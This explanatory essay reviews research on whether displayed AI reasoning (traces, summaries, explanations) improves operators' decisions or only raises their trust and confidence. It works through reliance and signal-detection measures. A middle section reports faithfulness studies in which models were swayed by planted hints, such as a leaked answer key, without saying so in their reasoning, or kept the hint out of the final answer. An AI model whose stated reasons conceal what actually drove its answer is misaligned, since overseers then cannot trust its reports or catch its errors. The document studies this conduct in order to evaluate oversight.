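# Whether showing operators an AI's reasoning improves their decisions or only their confidence

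## What a reasoning display is and what it is supposed to do for the operator

A reasoning display is the part of an AI system's interface that shows why the system recommends something, usually in a few lines or paragraphs of text beside the recommendation. Such displays became common once language models began to write out their reasoning at length before answering. The displays' stated purpose is to help the person who makes the final decision.

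An office manager, for example, might use an AI agent, a system that can act (search a mailbox, send messages, run code) as well as answer questions. Before sending the third-quarter forecast to an outside accountant, the agent asks for permission. Its reasons appear above the Approve button: the accountant asked for the forecast on Tuesday, this file is the latest version, and the address matches earlier correspondence. The manager is the operator, the person who must accept, reject or correct what an AI system recommends or proposes to do. The proposal to send the file is the advice. The text above the button is the rationale, meaning any displayed statement of reasons, whatever its source.

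Where it came from matters a good deal, and the operator usually cannot tell from the screen.

### Four texts that go by the name of reasoning

The reasoning trace, which researchers also call the chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. For the accountant's file it might run to several pages and include a wrong file opened first, a doubt about the address and a change of mind. A trace summary is a shortened rewrite of that text. An after-the-fact explanation is a justification the model writes once the answer is fixed, for instance when the manager asks "why this file?" The action log records what the agent did (searched the mailbox, opened two files, attached one), and is produced by the surrounding software, not the agent. It contains no reasons, but people often read it as part of the same account.

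These texts are poor substitutes for one another. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) rank them by distance from the model's internal computation and argue that each step away can lose something a checker needs. A summary may drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that would have shown how shaky the conclusion was, and it may read as more coherent than the original. Their experiments cover only internal activations and raw traces, so they did not test this claim about summaries. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured the gap between an agent's own account and the log. Across 5,851 real coding sessions, the agent's closing report referred to about one action in eleven.

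### What current products show

The large American developers do not release the raw trace. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A company building on Claude can get a summary written by a different model. On the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, even the summary is off unless the company requests it. The company can't easily get around this by prompting, because several of these models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

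OpenAI's documentation for models up to GPT-6.2 Astra describes a similar policy of withholding the raw reasoning and supplying a summary only on request. Google's mid-2026 documentation for Gemini 2.5 and the Gemini 3 series describes "thought summaries", which are also off by default. Google's Japanese-language page *Gemini の思考* adds that a summary can be empty and that software must allow for this.

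DeepSeek, by contrast, is a Chinese developer known for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, its V4 models return the chain of thought itself in a separate field, and thinking is on by default. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b also exposes its full trace, so whether operators can see the trace depends more on the kind of release than on the company.

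Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list two reasons developers withhold reasoning traces: competitors could train their own models on them, and the traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. An approval screen that shows "the reasoning" will therefore usually show a summary, unless the system runs on an open-weight model. Evidence about raw traces applies only partly to these summaries.

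### What showing the reasoning should achieve

The most common argument for a reasoning display is that it exposes errors. Google advises developers to read the model's thinking to find where it went wrong, and the same advice could apply to an operator. If the rationale for sending the forecast includes "this is the latest version" and the manager saved a newer one that morning, the manager can spot the mistake, which a request to send the file without a rationale would not have revealed.

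A rationale may also let operators add what they know, even if they find no flaw in the argument. Suppose that every stated reason is true, but the accountant left the firm on Monday and the agent had no way of finding out. Once the manager sees that the proposal rests on the old correspondence, they can supply the missing fact and correct the recipient.

The last argument is that showing reasoning helps operators trust the system as much as it deserves. In Lee and See's theory of trust in automation, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise it, people rely on a machine appropriately when they have accurate information about its performance, process and purpose. A rationale would supply the information about process. But that information has to be accurate, and the theory was developed around displays that human designers specified, whereas a language model's account of its process is generated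 by that same process.

A rival claim is that a written rationale mainly persuades. A fluent paragraph makes a recommendation seem thought through, whether the recommendation is right or wrong. Older evidence suggests that an explanation hardly needs content to have an effect. Eiband and colleagues found in 2019 that placebo explanations, which give no usable information, could still influence people's trust in a system.

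*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of the rival claim. In the study, 559 people worked on ten logic problems in the style of the American law school admission test, with help from an AI model. Some saw only the model's answer, some saw a full trace before it, and some saw a summary alongside it. The answer-only and summary groups both used GPT-5, so that comparison is clean. People who saw summaries did no better on the problems than people who saw only answers, but they trusted the system more and found it more appealing to use.

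That result counts against the idea that summaries expose errors. It is weaker evidence about operators who add what they know, because a logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it. The solver has no private knowledge to contribute, unlike the manager who knows that the accountant has left. Both sides may well be right about the same paragraph, since it may expose a mistake to an operator who checks it and reassure one who skims.

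### Trust, reliance and confidence

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different things as one. Trust is an attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct advice from wrong, separate from any general readiness to accept it. Confidence is how sure the operator feels about a decision, and it is well calibrated if, for example, the operator gets about 80% of decisions right when feeling 80% sure.

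An operator's trust in an agent, reliance on it, and confidence in a decision can change independently. A manager may distrust the agent but approve its request because forty more are waiting, while another may think highly of it and still open every attachment. Confidence can also rise simply because the text was easy to read, even though that has no bearing on whether the file should be sent.

In the logic-problem experiment, reasoning summaries raised trust but did not change performance. Participants in all three groups substantially overestimated their own scores, including those who saw no reasoning, so the displays cannot be the whole cause of the overconfidence. Fernandes and colleagues found that the displays were linked to overestimation through how appealing people found the interaction, not through how much they trusted the system. That analysis rests on correlations among things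 measured in the same session, so it is suggestive at best. Still, an organisation that surveys its operators' trust after adding a reasoning display will learn very little about their decisions.

### Faithfulness and the planted hint

A rationale is faithful to the extent that it reports what produced the answer. A model can write a sensible argument for a choice it made on other grounds, so a plausible rationale is not necessarily faithful. When Anthropic first made Claude's thinking visible, it acknowledged that models very often base decisions on factors that don't appear in their visible thinking.

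The standard test plants one of those factors deliberately. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gives a clear version of the procedure. The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer. Then the experimenter asks the same question again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option. The hint may be a remark that a Stanford professor favours that option, a fake answer key in the question's metadata, or a claim that someone obtained the answer by unauthorised access. If the model switches to the hinted option, the experimenter counts the hint as having influenced it. A judge, usually another model, then reads the trace to see whether it acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose traces do so:

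faithfulness rate = (influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all influenced answers)

This test became well known through a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, in which Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had swayed it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The models' unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so an operator should not take length as a sign of faithfulness.

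Newer models acknowledge hints more often, but part of the rise comes from the test. Young ran 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgment in 7,161 of 10,276 influenced answers (69.7%), with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its 2025 figure. Young gives three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed since the earlier test, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. It is therefore fairer to compare the two DeepSeek models under Young's conditions, where the newer one scored about 15 points higher, than to compare 25% in the earlier study with 89.9% in Young's.

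The measured rate also depends on the scoring method. A second method, which searched for keywords first and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. The rate varies by a comparable amount with the kind of hint. Traces acknowledged the supposed stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that the model had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time.

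No comparable number exists for the leading commercial models. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026 and found that none reports a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic still finds unfaithful thinking in its audits, though less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI, by contrast, reported that GPT-6 Astra was less faithful than an earlier model in some scenarios.

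A full set of tests would need more than the planted hint, which catches only one kind of failure, where the model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it. A model may also need the extra computation of writing a trace even though the words mean little. To detect that, researchers cut or alter the trace and see whether performance falls, as it should if the model relies on the words. The trace may also carry information in its exact wording that an ordinary reader can't see. In that case, performance will drop when the trace is replaced with a paraphrase that has the same apparent meaning.

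Planted hints also show how much of the trace is missing from the answer. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched both texts for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where a model had followed the hint.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The word search may overstate the gap, because traces are much longer than answers and some of the search terms ("source", "consistent") can turn up by chance. But the gap is unlikely to vanish. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B had hint-related words in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers, so an operator who saw only the reasons given in the answer would miss the hint every time. These experiments did not test whether a developer's summary of the trace would mention the hint.

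*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026) uses a more practical test, which is whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do next. A second model sees a question, the first model's answer and a slightly altered question, then predicts how the first model will answer the altered one. It does this with and without the first model's explanation, and the difference in accuracy measures the explanation's value. The explanations improved accuracy. This is close to what the office manager would find useful, since an explanation of why the agent chose this address ought to indicate what it would do with a similar one. However, the predictors were models, so the result does not establish that a busy person would gain as much.

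### Why faithfulness does not settle the matter

Even a faithful trace may not help the operator, and an unfaithful one may still contain a mistake that anyone with the right knowledge can catch. Li and colleagues describe a case relevant to both points, in which a model examined some C code and reported a security flaw. According to its explanation, null characters inside a string would make the program reserve too little memory, and copying the string would then overflow that memory. The explanation sounds expert but is wrong, because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character.

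A jury of three OpenAI models unanimously accepted the analysis. The jurors had the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer to compare it with. Across three tested models, juries of this kind marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It is not clear that more faithful traces would have helped, since the juries already had what they needed to spot the errors and did not use it. Human operators may do better or worse than these AI jurors.

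A human expert who received the same material rejected the null-character argument. To do so, the expert needed to know how C handles strings, not whether the trace reflected the model's internal computation. The same holds for the accountant's file. If the agent picked the address in a way it never mentioned, its claim that the address matches earlier correspondence is unfaithful, but the manager can still check the correspondence to see whether the claim is true.

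## How to tell better decisions from greater acceptance

Suppose the office manager's agent asks for approval 1,000 times in a year, and 900 of its requests are right and 100 are wrong. The manager can approve or reject each request, so each decision falls into one of four cells.

| | Advice right (900) | Advice wrong (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 720 | 50 (overreliance) |
| Rejected | 180 (underreliance) | 50 (mistakes caught) |

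The manager decides correctly on 770 of the 1,000 requests, approving 720 right ones and stopping 50 wrong ones, so overall accuracy is 77%. The manager also approves 50 of the 100 wrong requests, an overreliance rate of 50%, and stops 180 of the 900 right ones, an underreliance rate of 20%.

The next year the company puts a rationale above the Approve button. The manager now approves 810 of the 900 right requests and 67 of the 100 wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 84.3%, although the manager catches 33 mistakes instead of 50. That is possible because right requests are so much more common:

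accuracy = 0.9 × (share of right advice accepted) + 0.1 × (share of wrong advice rejected)

When 90% of the AI's advice is right, a one-point gain in accuracy on right advice makes up for a nine-point loss on wrong advice. A manager who approved everything unread would score 90%, better than in either year, but would catch none of the AI's errors. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes the person's ability to complement the AI as a central promise of keeping a person in the loop. Overall accuracy can't show whether the person is complementing the AI.

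*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that natural-language explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, a statistically significant gain. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, which is no reliable change. The paper counts a rise in the combined score for "appropriate reliance" as support for explanations, but warns against concluding that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

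Trust questionnaires are an even less direct measure of the four cells. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much people agreed with the AI's advice, and agreement includes agreeing with mistakes. People who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the system less. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A fall in trust after a new display is introduced may therefore be a good sign if it comes from operators who have started checking.

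Researchers often report only some of the measures needed to tell better decisions from greater acceptance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that set out to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 overreliance and only 8 underreliance.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Once all four cells are filled in, you can tell whether the manager's judgment has improved with a little arithmetic from signal detection theory. Psychologists developed the theory to separate how well people perceive something from how readily they report it.

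Imagine that each request gives the manager some impression of soundness. Right requests give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and some wrong requests look better than some right ones. The manager approves whatever looks sound enough. A rationale can help by pulling the two groups apart, so that mistakes look more like mistakes. It can also simply lower the bar for approval. Two numbers keep these effects separate:

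d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 90% becomes 1.28, and shares below half become negative. The measure d′ ("d prime") is how well the operator tells right advice from wrong, and it is zero when the operator accepts both equally often. The measure c is the acceptance threshold, and a negative value means that the operator leans towards accepting advice.

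In the year without rationales, the manager accepted 80% of right requests and 50% of wrong ones, which gives d′ = 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 and c = −0.42. In the year with rationales, the manager accepted 90% and 67%, so d′ stayed at 1.28 − 0.44 = 0.84 while c fell to −0.86. The manager was no better at telling right requests from wrong ones, and accuracy rose only because the manager accepted more requests.

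Approving more often is sometimes the better policy. The looser threshold led to 17 more wrong approvals and 90 fewer needless refusals, so it helped the company unless a wrong approval does more than about five times as much harm as a needless refusal. It probably does when a forecast goes to the wrong accountant. But an organisation can make the same trade with a one-line instruction to approve more freely, without displaying the AI's reasoning.

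The formulas assume that impressions of right and wrong advice follow bell curves of equal width. They also give no usable result for an operator who accepts everything, because z(100%) is infinite. Analysts usually solve this by adjusting the counts slightly.

In a study of 290 people, Benk and Miller (2026), *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found much the same pattern as in the invented example. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, while others saw recommendations that were right 70% of the time. A bare recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19 relative to working alone, and one with an explanation and uncertainty cues lowered it by 0.34. Discrimination did not differ significantly between the groups. People with more knowledge of the task discriminated better, but this knowledge had no effect on the threshold.

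That study measured the threshold for declaring a theme present, not for accepting advice, so its result applies here only by analogy. Participants who worked alone were also very cautious, with c at about 1.16. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but for people who start out missing many real themes, a somewhat looser threshold could just as well be a correction.

In other settings, the operator starts out too reluctant to accept the AI's advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including medical images, fake videos and online reviews. When the AI contradicted a person's initial judgment, the person adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. By the formulas above, that is a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, so these people only weakly distinguished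 right advice from wrong and leaned heavily towards rejecting it. Berger and colleagues suggest having the person and the AI decide separately, with a second person breaking the tie when they disagree, so that nobody has to judge advice. This was more accurate than giving advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

### What the operator would have decided alone

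The four cells leave out one thing, which is what the operator would have done without the advice. A manager who approves a right request may have been about to send the same file anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. They count only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed:

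relative AI reliance = (times a wrong person switched to right advice) ÷ (times a wrong person received right advice)

relative self-reliance = (times a right person resisted wrong advice) ÷ (times a right person received wrong advice)

In one experiment, 200 people classified 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake with advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. One group saw only the AI's answers, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced them. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, which was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Trust ratings barely differed, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7.

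Without highlighting, people in Schemmer and colleagues' study switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.04. Schemmer and colleagues read the 71.9% of wrong advice that people rejected as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, but people were stubborn and rejected right advice almost as often. With highlighting, d′ was about 0.23, which is still low but perhaps a real improvement. The task was extremely hard, since people working alone got only about 55% of the reviews right.

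*Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an experiment in which 126 people classified images, found the opposite on similar measures. Explanations shown beside confidence scores made people better at resisting wrong advice but worse at adopting right advice. An evaluator would call that display a success if they measured only overreliance and a failure if they measured only underreliance.

Another objection to all these measures is that they judge decisions by how they turned out. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) quotes a common definition, under which people rely appropriately on an AI when they agree with its correct recommendations and disagree with its incorrect ones. But someone who follows advice that has a 90% chance of being right has decided well, even if the advice proves wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead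 compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and judges the probabilities perfectly. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own judgment.

A made-up example shows how their method works. Suppose the manager and the agent disagree 100 times. Given the information on the screen, the agent is 80% likely to be right in 60 of these cases and only 25% likely in the other 40. Always siding with the agent would give 58 correct decisions on average (48 + 10), and always siding with the manager would give 42 (12 + 30). The ideal decision-maker would side with the agent in the 60 cases and with the manager in the 40, and would average 78 correct decisions (48 + 30). So combining the two could add at most 20 correct decisions on average (78 − 58).

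The real manager sides with the agent 70 times but can't tell the two groups of cases apart, and gets 53.2 on average. An ideal decision-maker who had to side with the agent 70 times would choose the best 70 and get 73. Guo and colleagues split the manager's shortfall at that point:

reliance loss = (78 − 73) ÷ 20 = 0.25

discrimination loss = (73 − 53.2) ÷ 20 = 0.99

Nearly all of the loss comes from siding with the agent in the wrong cases. Warning the manager to rely less on the agent would make decisions worse. If the manager sided with the agent the ideal 60 times but still chose those cases at random, the average would fall to 51.6, because the agent is right more often than the manager when they disagree.

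Guo and colleagues applied the method to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission test questions with AI help. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The new analysis found that people did rely on it too much, but that this accounted for very little of the loss in performance. Most of the loss came from failing to distinguish when to follow the AI from when not to, and none of the explanation formats reduced that loss significantly. If that holds more widely, lowering operators' trust in general would address the smaller problem.

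The framework assumes that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker, who already has the case and the AI's answer and could work out the rest. This assumption is reasonable when the explanation is a set of highlighted words in a review. It fits an agent's rationale less well, because the agent may have read emails that the manager has never opened, and the rationale may be the only place where their contents appear.

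### Measuring confidence

None of these measures includes how sure the operator feels, so confidence needs a separate measure. Suppose two managers, Maria and Tom, each make ten decisions and get seven right. Maria says she is 70% sure of every decision, while Tom says he is 90% sure of the seven he got right and 40% sure of the three he got wrong.

Maria is perfectly calibrated, since she is right exactly as often as she expects, but her confidence doesn't show which of her decisions to check. Tom is poorly calibrated, because he is always right when he says 90% and always wrong when he says 40%. His confidence is still far more useful to his employer, who can catch every mistake by having a colleague review his 40% decisions.

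Confidence discrimination, or metacognitive sensitivity, is how well a person's confidence distinguishes their correct decisions from their incorrect ones. One way to measure it is the probability that the person was more confident in a randomly chosen correct decision than in a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting a tie as half. Maria scores 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and Tom scores 1.

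The Brier score combines calibration and confidence discrimination. It is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an incorrect one, and lower is better:

Maria: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

Tom: 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.4 − 0)² = 0.055

Now suppose that a fluent rationale makes Maria 85% sure of every decision, while she still gets seven out of ten right. Her Brier score worsens only from 0.21 to about 0.23, and her confidence discrimination stays at 0.5. The clearest sign of trouble is the 15-point gap between her confidence and her accuracy. An evaluator should report that gap and the confidence discrimination separately, because a change in either can be hard to see from the Brier score alone.

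The same distinction applies to the confidence scores an AI displays. According to the signal-detection analysis in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people can do better with a less accurate AI than with a more accurate one if the less accurate AI's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply.

### Traces, summaries and two-sided explanations compared

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compares most of the displays an operator might see and gives enough figures to apply these measures. In the experiment, high-school graduates recruited online each saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They had studied these subjects but mostly could not solve the problems, so they had to judge the AI's answer largely from what was on the screen.

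The answers came from DeepSeek-R1, and each participant saw four right and four wrong. Participants said whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five displays:

- the answer only
- the full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini
- a one-sided explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek-V3, argued that the answer was correct
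- a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek-V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not

The last two columns of the table apply the formulas for d′ and c to the acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues published.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
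| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones. A display that merely persuaded would have raised both. The trace also had the highest d′ of the five conditions, marginally above the two-sided explanation, and the two tied on accuracy at 60.4%. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

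They also say that only the two-sided explanation led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than seeing the answer alone, but summaries did so too, by smaller margins. On their measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, the answer-only group did worst, at 47.3% against 41.9% for the trace. In a footnote, they attribute this to participants knowing too little to judge an answer by itself. That may well be so, but it implies that the explanations gave participants something to judge by.

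The criticism applies more strongly to one-sided explanations. They raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 14 points, but they were also the only display that raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points.

The sample is far too small to settle the matter in the trace's favour. The published percentages imply about 100 judgments of wrong answers per display. Participants accepted 45 of 96 wrong answers with two-sided explanations and 52 of 96 with the answer only, a difference of 7 points. If every judgment is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 21-point reduction to a 7-point increase. The trace's advantage in d′ over the answer alone is 0.42, with an interval from about −0.09 to 0.93. There is no detectable difference between the trace and the two-sided explanation.

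Even those intervals are too narrow, because each person made eight judgments and some people accept answers more readily than others. Half of the problems were the same for everyone, so about half of the judgments of wrong answers concern the same two problems. One unusually convincing trace could therefore have shifted the result. Palod and colleagues give no significance tests for these comparisons. Detecting a gain in d′ as large as the trace's would take roughly three times as many people per display, even without allowing for repeated judgments. The modest advantage of summaries here is especially uncertain, because Fernandes and colleagues found no such gain in their much larger experiment.

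The comparison between one-sided and two-sided explanations is still suggestive, since the same model wrote both. Adding the case against an answer cut acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right ones by 6. Most of that change is a shift in the threshold, from −0.42 back to about its level with no explanation, with perhaps a small gain in discrimination. The objections were sometimes weak. For a correct answer to a calculus problem, the model's reasons for doubt were mostly mistakes someone might have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half. Other experiments give better evidence on whether counterarguments improve judgment or only slow people down.

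Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem, and accuracy varied with what they said.

| Display | "I know the answer" | "I might, given time" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

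People who already knew the answer did best with no explanation. Those who did not know it did better with any of the four displays than with the answer alone. Two-sided explanations worked best for people who thought they might solve the problem given time, and traces worked best for those who had no idea how to solve it. But the groups are small. Scores such as 61.5% and 76.9% would match 8 and 10 correct answers out of 13, so the ranking within a column means little.

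Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. This order is close to the reverse of how much the texts could reveal about the AI's reasoning. The traces were the only texts DeepSeek-R1 wrote while working on the problem, and the one-sided explanations came from a different model that had seen only the question and the answer.

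The counts behind the traces' low helpfulness rating can be calculated from the published percentages. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and only 11 of 49 wrong ones. This may be partly because participants rated the trace after judging the answer, and someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to praise the reasoning behind it. A confused trace may also have been a useful warning that the answer was wrong. Either way, a company that chose the display operators said was most helpful would have picked the one-sided explanation, with which people accepted the most wrong answers.

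## First question: can the operator check the reasoning?

Most participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment had no good way to check what the AI told them, but the office manager can look things up in the mailbox.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, they think it matters much less whether the explanation describes the AI's actual reasoning.

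### What makes an answer checkable

The main example in Fok and Weld's paper is a maze. An AI reports that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Someone who sees only this answer has to solve the maze to check it, and will probably trust the AI blindly or ignore it instead. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall, which avoids what may be a long search for a path.

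Most explanations that researchers have tested don't let the operator check the AI's answer without redoing the task. Suppose an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words that influenced it most, which praise the special effects. The highlighting may accurately show what influenced the AI, but the review goes on to call the film terrible, and the operator can only find that out by reading the review, which was the original task. Highlighting works much better when the question is where Einstein was born and the AI highlights a sentence from a trusted source saying he was born in Ulm, because that sentence settles the question.

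Comparisons are harder to check. If a maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, a path to one exit proves that someone can reach it, but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing people the path to the recommended exit would not help, while showing the shortest path to all three would. They did not test this, but it matters because many recommendations at work are comparisons, such as the cheapest supplier, the most likely diagnosis or the latest version of a file. If the rationale covers only the recommended option, the operator still has to compare it with the others.

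An explanation can also help by exposing a bad reason. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung, a doctor should be suspicious. Fok and Weld think this seldom works, because an AI often makes mistakes for credible reasons, so nothing looks wrong. It can also be right for a bad reason. A person who spots the flaw may then reject a correct answer, and even if they don't, they must still solve the problem from scratch. Some answers, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, are uncertain whatever the explanation.

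To support the theory, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such advantage, and in three the person and the AI together outperformed either alone even without explanations. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so knowing which ones had worked may have influenced their judgments. For instance, they classified written arguments about law-school logic questions as uncheckable, although a careful reader can test each step of such an argument.

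Whether a person can check an answer also depends on whether they know enough about the task to recognise a correct solution. An expert could refute the false claim about null characters in C code, but most office managers could not.

### The effort of checking

Even an operator who could check a rationale may not bother. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, usually unconsciously. When checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many people do neither and accept the advice. On this view, overreliance is a choice designers can influence, not an inevitable bias.

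Suppose that one in ten of the requests the office manager receives is wrong, a wrong approval costs $60 to fix, and checking catches half of the mistakes. Each check then saves $3 on average (0.1 × 0.5 × $60). If the manager's time costs $60 an hour and a check means searching the mailbox for five minutes, the check costs $5 and isn't worth doing. If the rationale links to the right email and the check takes one minute, it costs $1 and is worth doing. The manager may still skip it, because it takes up the manager's time while the company pays for any mistake.

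Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory in five studies with 731 people. Each participant saw mazes with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path always went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced overreliance. If the published estimate is in log-odds, as it appears to be, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were nearly six times as high without the path (95% interval about 2.4 to 16 times). The theory predicts this pattern because people can solve a small maze about as quickly as they can check a path through it, so the path saves them little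 time.

The next study is more relevant to AI systems that explain themselves in prose. Another 170 people saw the same paths as written directions ("left, left, up, right"). The directions contained all the information in the highlighted path, but readers had to trace them through the maze step by step. People accepted wrong exits more often with written directions than with highlighting, and about as often as people who saw no explanation.

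Making mistakes more obvious helped a good deal. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. In a separate study of 114 people, overreliance was also lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The last study measured how much pay people would give up to have an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path than for written directions, which suggests they knew the highlighted path saved them work.

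The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because anyone who followed the path could see every mistake. A written rationale can leave out the information that would reveal a mistake. The same team had also tried the idea in two studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped both early because they saw no sign of a large effect. They suggest that people could skim even five paragraphs for the answer, so highlighting it saved little effort. That fits the theory, but they arrived at it after seeing the results.

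### Why earlier explanations rarely helped

Before language models could write fluent rationales, researchers mostly tested simpler explanations, such as highlighted words, numerical weights and if-then rules. Early studies often reported that these made people more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) pointed out that the AI in those studies was much better at the task than the people were. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. An explanation that simply made people accept more of the AI's advice would have raised their scores, and using the AI alone would have been more accurate still.

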